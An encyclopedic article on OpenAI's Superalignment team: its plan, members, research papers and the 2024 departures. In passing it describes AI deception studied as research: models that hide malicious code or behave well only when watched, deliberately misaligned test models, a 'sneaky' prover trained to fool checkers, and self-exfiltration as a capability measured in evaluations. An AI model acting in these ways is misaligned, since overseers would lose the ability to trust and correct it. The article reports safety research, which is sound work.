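# The people of OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024: roles, research and later careers

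## How the team was formed and who led it

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from July 2023 to May 2024. Its job was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to do what people intend. A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably do that, and in 2023 the standard remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. The method depends on the raters' judgment. In an August 2023 interview for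 the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike told Rob Wiblin that RLHF worked because most of ChatGPT's tasks were still simple enough for a person to see which answer was better.

Harder tasks do not meet that condition. Suppose a model writes a program too long for the rater to follow. If the rater approves it because it looks right, the training rewards the model for writing programs that look right. Leike explained to Wiblin that RLHF trains a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, whereas its developers want it to avoid all mistakes. A capable enough system could exploit the difference, for instance by hiding malicious code in a program. Raters would be unable to tell a system that shares their aims from one that behaves well only when observed.

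OpenAI expected that humans would be unable to check most of the work of a superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, could not yet write code too complicated for humans to check, and Leike described the team's subject as alignment problems "that we don't really have yet".

### The July 2023 announcement

Sutskever and Leike set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. Their goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They added in a footnote that success would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community.

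Later that month, Leike explained the schedule to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP. The four-year deadline fell in mid-2027. Leike wanted the team to know which techniques would work by mid-2025 and to have mostly finished its main tool by mid-2026. He said that if models were not good enough by then, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off. The researchers had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful.

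The main tool was to be an "automated alignment researcher", a roughly human-level AI that does alignment research. Leike pictured people handing over one kind of task after another (running experiments, reading the results, proposing the next step) until machines did 99% or 99.9% of the work. The first such system would work out how to align a somewhat better successor, which would then continue the research, so the first system would not be expected to align a superintelligence itself. Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought judging research is easier than producing it, so people with AI assistance might keep control of work they could not have done themselves.

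Filan objected that alignment research takes creativity, planning and a good understanding of how AI goes wrong, and that a system with all of those may already be dangerous. He asked Leike what would be left for such a system to solve if its makers could already align it. Leike answered that nobody knew in which order models would acquire skills, and that developers could measure the dangerous ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's computers, alongside the useful ones. He also thought the system would need no long-range goals, since people could give it small, self-contained tasks. Filan doubted that, because choosing the next experiment already requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that developers could put the wider aim in the instructions and reward only the quality of the immediate suggestion. That weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer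 it, because the system would still be working with the wider aim in view.

Sutskever and Leike listed five lines of work. The first, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone. For example, one model writes code, a second writes a critique that points to a bug, and a person only has to confirm the bug. To measure how well this works, Leike described a test in which researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and count how often people find it with and without the AI's help. Researchers also train a copy of the model to tell the flawed answer from the sound one. If the copy detects flaws that the critiques leave out, the critiques cannot be trusted to include everything the model can detect.

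The researchers studied generalization: whether a model trained on easy problems, which people can mark, would also behave as intended on hard problems whose answers nobody checks. This question motivated the team's later paper on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model.

In the announcement, OpenAI used "robustness" to mean an automated search for bad behavior, and "automated interpretability" to mean a similar search of a model's internals. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network's internal activity represents. OpenAI had started work on automating it before the team existed. Its researchers showed GPT-4 the activity of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and had it explain each one. Leike told Filan that the explanations were mostly not very good, but the method could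 run on every neuron in the network, and a model could score the results.

The last line of research was adversarial testing, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its other methods caught them. Leike wanted to give such a model a harmless goal, such as persuading a person to say a catchphrase, so that a successful deception would do no damage. He also insisted on keeping some methods out of training and using them only as checks, because a model trained on a test can pass it without being aligned.

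### The compute pledge

The team hoped that most of these methods would improve as researchers used more computing power on them. Leike described the strategy to Filan as turning compute into alignment. OpenAI therefore pledged in the announcement to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", but people soon remembered the pledge in simpler terms. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Leike, said OpenAI was giving 20% of its computational resources to the project. Leike explained that "secured to date" covered all the compute the company could use in July 2023 and all it had on order. Compute that OpenAI bought later did not count, so the pledge would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. Leike also said the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this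 particular team", and that another group might spend much of it on scaling up methods his researchers had developed.

OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the researchers never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. According to the same article, the team never received anything close to the promised share.

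In 2023 Leike defended the figure, telling Filan that it was large enough to show the company was serious and that a much larger one would have left OpenAI short of compute for training new models. In Twitter posts reproduced in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on the subject until then. Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable models even faster. Leike did not give a figure, and thought the right comparison was with other spending on alignment.

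### The two leads

Sutskever's background was in mainstream machine learning. In 2012, as a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, he worked with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky to build AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. He joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in 2013 and worked on sequence-to-sequence learning, a method that turns one string of symbols into another, as in translation. He left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. By 2023 he was on its board and had been its chief scientist for more than seven years. OpenAI announced that he had made superintelligence alignment his "core research focus".

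Leike had spent most of his career on alignment. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, and then held a short fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He then spent four years at DeepMind, where he worked on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, a form of scalable oversight in which each AI assistant helps people supervise the next one on a harder task. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021 to run alignment. According to AIwire, his team there aimed to train models with human feedback, train models that help people evaluate, and train models that do alignment research. The second and third aims became the core of the Superalignment plan, which was largely Leike's existing program with far more compute.

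OpenAI announced no division of work between the two men. Leike explained the research plan and the hiring in long interviews, and some of his remarks to Filan suggest what Sutskever contributed. Leike had first wanted to avoid relying on generalization by continually training models on the kinds of task they would meet in use. He later became interested in studying generalization, and he mentioned that Sutskever had been raising the question a lot. Sutskever also had a more speculative interest in how to "summon" the concepts that matter for alignment from a model trained on a vast range of text. He liked to ask whether the model loves humanity. Sutskever also kept asking the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to define love and goodness in terms of complexity theory, Aaronson told Filan. Leike treated this as an engineering problem. He said a model like GPT-4 could already describe human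 morality quite well, so the question was how developers could extract that knowledge and use it as a training signal.

Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

### Size, recruitment and neighboring teams

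The team had "about 20-ish people" in July 2023. Leike told Filan that it might reach 30 by the end of the year and would probably never pass a hundred, because it planned to grow mainly by adding AI workers.

Most of the first members already worked at OpenAI. The company's earlier alignment team was split into "practical alignment", which worked on the newest models and had concentrated on GPT-4, and "scalable alignment", which worked on problems that would arise with later systems. After ChatGPT's success, the practical work spread across many product teams, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, came to work on it. The scalable half became the Superalignment team. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the old alignment team had joined, and researchers from elsewhere in the company came too.

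The rest of the team would be new hires. Leike told Wiblin that he expected to hire at least ten people before the end of 2023, as research engineers, research scientists and research managers. He did not require a doctorate or a background in alignment. Most of the people he hoped to hire had never worked on alignment, partly because few people had, and partly because he saw it as a machine learning problem and thought a good experimenter could learn the rest on the job. He wanted people who could write code, run many small experiments and find faults in very large training runs.

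Other groups at OpenAI worked on safety at the same time. The Safety Systems team worked on models already in use, improving their refusals, fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and monitoring for abuse. A Policy Research team tested models for dangerous capabilities. By December 2023 there was also a Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of new models. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) presents Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness as replacements for an older trust and safety division, but Superalignment was by then five months old and had grown out of the alignment team. Because several teams worked on safety, outsiders could easily mistake anyone who did so at OpenAI for a member of the Superalignment team.

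### Who counts as a member

OpenAI published no list of members with the announcement. The post lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors, and in September 2026 its footer credited "Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the Superalignment team" as contributors. The post therefore names only three of about twenty members. The other names have to come from papers, people's own accounts of their careers and press reports, which are not equally reliable.

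A *documented member* is someone whom OpenAI or a paper naming the team identified as a member, or who has said they were one. Sutskever, Leike and Aschenbrenner meet this definition. Collin Burns does too, because Leike, speaking as co-lead, told Filan that Burns was leading the generalization work.

A *reported member* is someone whom only journalists have identified as part of the team. These reports may well be right, but reporters often rely on unnamed sources, and headline writers can easily change "safety researcher" to "Superalignment researcher".

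The weakest grade, *co-author only*, is for people who co-wrote a paper with team members but for whom there is no other evidence of membership. Co-authorship is weak evidence because researchers at OpenAI work across teams, and Leike expected other groups to adopt his team's methods. The paper on explaining GPT-2's neurons also came out before OpenAI created the team in July 2023, so having co-written it cannot show that someone was a member.

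The best-known count of departures is easy to misread without these distinctions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Sharon Goldman that only about 16 of about 30 people working on "AGI safety" remained (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight people who had left: OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

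Kokotajlo's figure of 30 counts everyone who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, whatever their team, though it happens to match the size that Leike had forecast for the Superalignment team. Goldman describes only Sutskever and Leike as belonging to Superalignment. A name on the list is good evidence that the person worked on AGI safety and left in 2024, but membership of the team needs separate proof, which exists for Burns and has to be found for each of the others.

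## The researchers and what they worked on

Most of the evidence about the staff comes from four research papers, each of which credits the work to a named part of the team. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) credits the Superalignment Generalization team. The other three papers came out in mid-2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) credits Superalignment's interpretability team. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) credits Superalignment's scalable oversight team, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits a Superalignment Games team.

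In all four papers, the credit appears in the footnotes that mark the lead researchers, which is good reason to count those researchers as documented members. The other co-authors are not counted as members unless separate evidence places them on the team.

| Part of the team | Paper | Lead researchers | Other signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Burns and colleagues | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Collin Burns, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Pavel Izmailov, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu | Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
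| Interpretability | Gao and colleagues | Tom Dupré la Tour, Leo Gao, Henk Tillman, Jeffrey Wu | Gabriel Goh, Jan Leike, Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Rajan Troll |
| Scalable oversight | McAleese and colleagues | Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Nat McAleese, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Rai (Michael) Pokorny, Maja Trębacz | Jan Leike |
| Games | Kirchner and colleagues | Yining Chen, Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Jan Leike, Nat McAleese |

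There are 17 lead researchers. Sutskever, Leike and William Saunders, who has described his time on the team, bring the total to 20. Leike gave the same figure for the team's size in July 2023, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the team kept hiring and some members may never have led a paper.

These papers show that Kirchner and Wu, who are on Goldman's list of departures, were members of the team, as Burns was. Burda co-wrote the games paper but isn't marked as a lead researcher, and Steven Bills co-wrote an interpretability paper from before the team existed, so both count only as co-authors. John Schulman, Todor Markov and Jonathan Uesato are not listed as authors on any of the four papers.

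Accounts of Izmailov's role conflict. Gizmodo reported that he was on OpenAI's reasoning team and had spent some time on safety. Both accounts could be right if he changed teams or divided his time.

### Generalization

Burns, who led this work, was also first author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), which is about finding out what a model knows without giving it correct answers to learn from. Yining Chen had co-written a 2020 paper on self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. Both subjects are close to the group's question of how much a model can learn from a teacher that knows less than it does.

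In July 2023 Leike told Filan that the researchers were splitting datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and harder ones, then looking for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. By December they had moved to a more difficult test, in which the small model labeled everything and the large model learned from those labels, including the wrong ones.

The small model stood in for a human supervisor and the large one for a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues began by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct answers, which made it the weak supervisor. This model then labeled a fresh set of examples and got some of them wrong. Next the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally they trained the large model on the correct answers instead, to find the ceiling, meaning how well it could do with perfect teaching.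 They scored the student by the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that it had covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In an invented example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered is 0.5. The measure is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

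A student might not score above 0, since training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the errors. Burns and colleagues hoped it would, because a large pretrained model has already learned a great deal about most tasks. The supervisor's labels would then only have to indicate which task the trainers mean, rather than teach the student anything new.

The researchers used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. In the detailed results, the median was only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, so plain training probably works less well for the widest gaps than the introduction suggests.

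The researchers got much better results by adding a "confidence loss", a term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when it differs from the supervisor's label. For the widest gap in size between supervisor and student, the median rose to nearly 80%. When the two were close in size, the term made little difference or made results somewhat worse.

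On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap between weak and strong models. The researchers had more success when they used intermediate models, with a small model labeling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next. The method gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. It was a small-scale version of the team's plan to have each AI system help align its successor.

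Reward modeling was the task closest to real alignment work, and it had the worst results. The models had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as the reward model does in RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap by first training the student on the text of the conversations, without the ratings. They presented all their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

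They also named two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. One is that a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give, including any mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small language models. The larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than the smaller students did.

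The other difference is that the answers may have leaked into the training data. GPT-4's vast training text probably included questions much like those in the tests, so it in effect already contained human examples of good performance. Nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work in that way, and its knowledge may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever had helped build in 2012, to supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained without classification labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet. That is encouraging, but recognizing objects in photographs is easy for people.

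### Later work on weak-to-strong generalization

Later researchers have mostly tried to explain when the effect occurs and how large it can be. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on the student's improvement. In simplified form:

student's error ≥ teacher's error − C × √(disagreement between student and teacher)

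Here C is a constant, and error and disagreement both measure how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. A student can therefore beat its teacher by a wide margin only if it disagrees with the teacher substantially, but ordinary training on the teacher's labels pushes the student to agree. This fits Burns and colleagues' earlier results. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, their students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data, and the confidence loss helped by letting the student disagree.

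The theorem has a matching upper limit, under which the student could end up worse than its teacher by the same margin, so it can't explain why students usually improve. For a different kind of task, predicting a number, Yao and colleagues proved that the student outperforms its teacher, but they needed an added assumption about the models' confidence. In their experiments, small GPT-2 and Pythia models learned to pick the more harmless of two answers. More capable teachers produced more accurate students. The students' calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) depended partly on the teacher's.

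By 2026 there was a body of research on weak-to-strong generalization. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes most of the theoretical work on the subject as being about when a student outperforms its teacher. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of the student's earlier training, which also causes the leakage problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a new training method.

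Other researchers have combined weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight, which helps the weak supervisor. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining the two because each has limitations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a gain from one such combination. Burns and colleagues had described the two approaches as complementary in 2023.

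### Interpretability

Jeffrey Wu and William Saunders managed much of this work. Wu had helped write OpenAI's early papers on training language models from human preferences and, with Leike and Schulman, its 2022 statement *Our approach to alignment research*. METR, an AI evaluation group that Saunders later joined, states in its profile *William Saunders* that he had a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and had worked at Google and Ought. In *William S's Shortform*, Saunders wrote that he worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on "the Alignment team, which eventually became the Superalignment team".

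The two men led the project behind *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which came out on 9 May, before the team existed. A neuron in a language model is a single unit that produces a number for each piece of text the model reads. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain what makes a neuron active, and Saunders worked out how to score the explanations. GPT-4 first read passages marked with the neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on text, and the researchers compared the prediction with the real activity. Bills built much of the system and compared its explanations with ones written by people.

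GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In the post "Language models can explain neurons in language models", OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Most of the neurons they explained were not very interesting, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

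Even the good scores may have been too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes tests of whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its explanation and no others, and whether changing the neuron changed the model's behavior accordingly. The explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect. Leo Gao had noticed a related fault during the original project. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" got a high score.

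Gao, who had earlier studied what goes wrong when developers optimize a model too hard against a learned reward, became the main contributor to the team's next large interpretability project. Single neurons are hard to explain partly because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activity into a much longer list of features, called latents, with only a few switched on at a time. If x is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at one point, the autoencoder computes

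z = TopK(W(x − b))

where W and b are values it learns, and TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z, and training reduces the difference. Earlier autoencoders had penalized activity in general, which also weakened the latents that ought to be strongly active. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK, which lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly.

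The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Very large autoencoders tend to have many "dead" latents, which never activate. The researchers used countermeasures that reduced the share of dead latents from as much as 90% to 7%. But when they replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power.

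Researchers outside OpenAI soon combined the two lines of research. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which language models write explanations for the latents of sparse autoencoders, much as GPT-4 had done for neurons.

Wu managed the core researchers on the autoencoder project, according to its list of contributions. He and Leike had managed the staff on the earlier neuron project. Saunders recalled that he himself was later promoted to manage a separate group of four. That group studied how features work in context and released an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. Wu's role on the autoencoder project therefore doesn't show that he led all the team's interpretability work.

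Goh, Troll and Radford contributed suggestions and advice to the autoencoder paper, which is not enough to place them on the team. Cammarata and Dan Mossing co-authored the neuron paper, but that alone does not place them on the team either.

### Scalable oversight

Saunders had begun by working on scalable oversight. In 2022 he was first author of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, written with Wu, Bills, Leike and others. The paper trained models to point out errors in answers. McAleese and colleagues later used the method with GPT-4-family models and real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data.

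The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train a critic called CriticGPT. In 2023, Leike had proposed planting flaws as a way to measure oversight. In this project, the method also supplied most of the training data.

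Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human critics were the kind of people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that they were not the best reviewers available. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

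The researchers did not test whether better critiques lead to better models. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, and warned that a critic might add consistent biases of its own. The programs were also short, so the result provides little evidence about large projects spread over many files.

Kirchner and colleagues approached oversight by training a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and Yining Chen contributed equally and tossed a coin for the order of their names. The training was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, played on grade-school math problems. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round the verifier trained on a mixture of both kinds of solution, so it got better at spotting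 wrong solutions and the prover had to adapt.

The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The first result suggests that writing for a small model can make a large model's work clearer to humans. The second means that the same training also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, which is useful for testing but plainly shouldn't be released.

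The method reduced accuracy too. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, though its solutions were hard to follow. The method also relied on known correct answers, which would not exist for the problems that most concerned the Superalignment team.

Kirchner later returned to the team's original goal of automating alignment research. In 2026, he, Yueh-Han Chen and Jiaxin Wen wrote *Automated researchers can mitigate well-characterized alignment failures*, which *SIGMA* (2026) cites.

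### The Fast Grants program

The team also tried to attract outside researchers to its field. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The topics included weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, and applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised to respond within four weeks of that date.

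OpenAI did not name anyone as head of the grant program. The announcement's list of contributors has Aschenbrenner first and Leike second, with Burns, Izmailov, McAleese, Saunders and Sutskever further down. Aschenbrenner is also listed first in the team's launch post. He may well have organized the grants, but the order of a credit list is weak evidence for that. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI administered the program and at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization.

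## How members left in 2024, and the reasons they gave

Sutskever stopped working with the team in November 2023, when he helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and resigned from the company about six months later. In the nine months after Altman's removal, several members resigned. OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, one of whom had already changed teams, and reassigned the remaining members when it closed the team in May 2024.

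### The November 2023 board crisis

Most of the evidence about Sutskever's motives comes from Musk's lawsuit. In his October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified that OpenAI's independent directors had asked him for evidence about Altman and that he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

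Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is therefore good evidence of what Sutskever believed but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done.

Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the firing, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He confirmed the timing at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore considering it in 2022, before the Superalignment team existed, so the team's own troubles can't have been the original cause. His testimony also suggests that the firing had a longer history than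 many people in the field assumed when they asked "What did Ilya see?" and suspected that some alarming result had prompted it. He also told the court that a company whose executives lack correct information is badly placed to reach "any grand goal", as Maxwell Zeff reported in a WIRED newsletter.

Helen Toner, another of the directors who removed Altman, testified that they were concerned about his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Former directors had also argued that safety concerns made the removal necessary. OpenAI's new board rejected that argument, saying its review had found that the decision did not arise from concern about the pace of AI development (Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). The two positions overlap more than they appear to, since a director who distrusts the chief executive also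 has reason to worry about safety.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed their letter and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Aschenbrenner did not sign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Leike hadn't either, which would mean the team's two leads took different sides on Altman's return. Aschenbrenner thought the board had lost too much trust to stay, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it.

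Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Some reports said Sutskever kept leading the team remotely, but people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that after Thanksgiving he had no access to that work and no part in directing it. Sutskever's name is on the weak-to-strong paper of December 2023, but he could have done his share before the crisis. In practice, Leike probably led the team alone for its last six months.

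### Saunders resigns

William Saunders was the first member known to have resigned in 2024. Writing online as William_S, he said he had resigned on 15 February and described his three years at the company, but did not say why he had left. He replied "No comment" when another user asked why he was posting.

That summer, Saunders explained his departure on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* quotes him as saying that he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". He had sometimes wondered whether OpenAI was more like the Titanic or the Apollo program. The Titanic's owners called it unsinkable and carried too few lifeboats, whereas Apollo had enough redundancy to bring Apollo 13's crew home after a serious failure. He accused OpenAI of putting newer and shinier products first. In a later email to Business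 Insider, he wrote that no new technology could be free of risk, and that he wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps" to prevent it.

### The April dismissals

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the matter, and its reporters could not establish what the two men had leaked.

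A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had moved Izmailov off the team before dismissing him (*OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit*). That would explain why The Information described him as a reasoning researcher who had spent time on safety. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Soon after the team closed, Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023, a couple of months after the Superalignment announcement, he had written a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at the company. He first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still had a link to internal slides, but the outsiders could not open it.

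He said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that already public because the team had announced a four-year plan. He was partly right, since the announcement implied a mid-2027 deadline for the team, but a deadline for solving alignment is not quite the same as a date by which the company is planning for AGI.

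Aschenbrenner believed he was fired for a minor offense because of an earlier dispute. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him this warning was the reason he was being fired instead of just warned again.

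Aschenbrenner also said that a company lawyer had interviewed him shortly before his dismissal. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI and government involvement, what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the document, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders. He conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers" and might have been more diplomatic. He said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him openly over their disagreements.

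OpenAI denied that the memo was the cause. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). She also disputed his description of the security incident, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company" (quoted by CryptoSlate).

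The two sides disagree about the order of events as well as the motive. According to the Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, executives told the staff that April, and Aschenbrenner wrote to the board afterward. By his own account, the incident happened after he wrote the memo, and so while he worked at OpenAI. Either he and Bourgeois meant different incidents, or one of them has the order wrong.

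The detailed evidence about the motive is Aschenbrenner's own recollection of private conversations, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* relies on the same interview. Bourgeois's on-the-record denial is very short, and she did not say whether the earlier warning had affected the penalty. The shared document may have prompted the dismissal, and the warning may have made the penalty harsher. In that case Aschenbrenner's account would be largely correct, and OpenAI could still say that it did not fire him for his security concerns.

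### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his farewell statement, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" and praised its leaders, including Altman. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Under oath in 2025, he gave much the same reason, saying he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

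Sutskever has been consistent, but the praise is hard to reconcile with a memo that had called Altman a habitual liar six months earlier. He also had money at stake when he testified, because he still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Neither fact shows that his answer was untrue, but both are reasons not to treat his silence about safety as proof that he had no such concerns.

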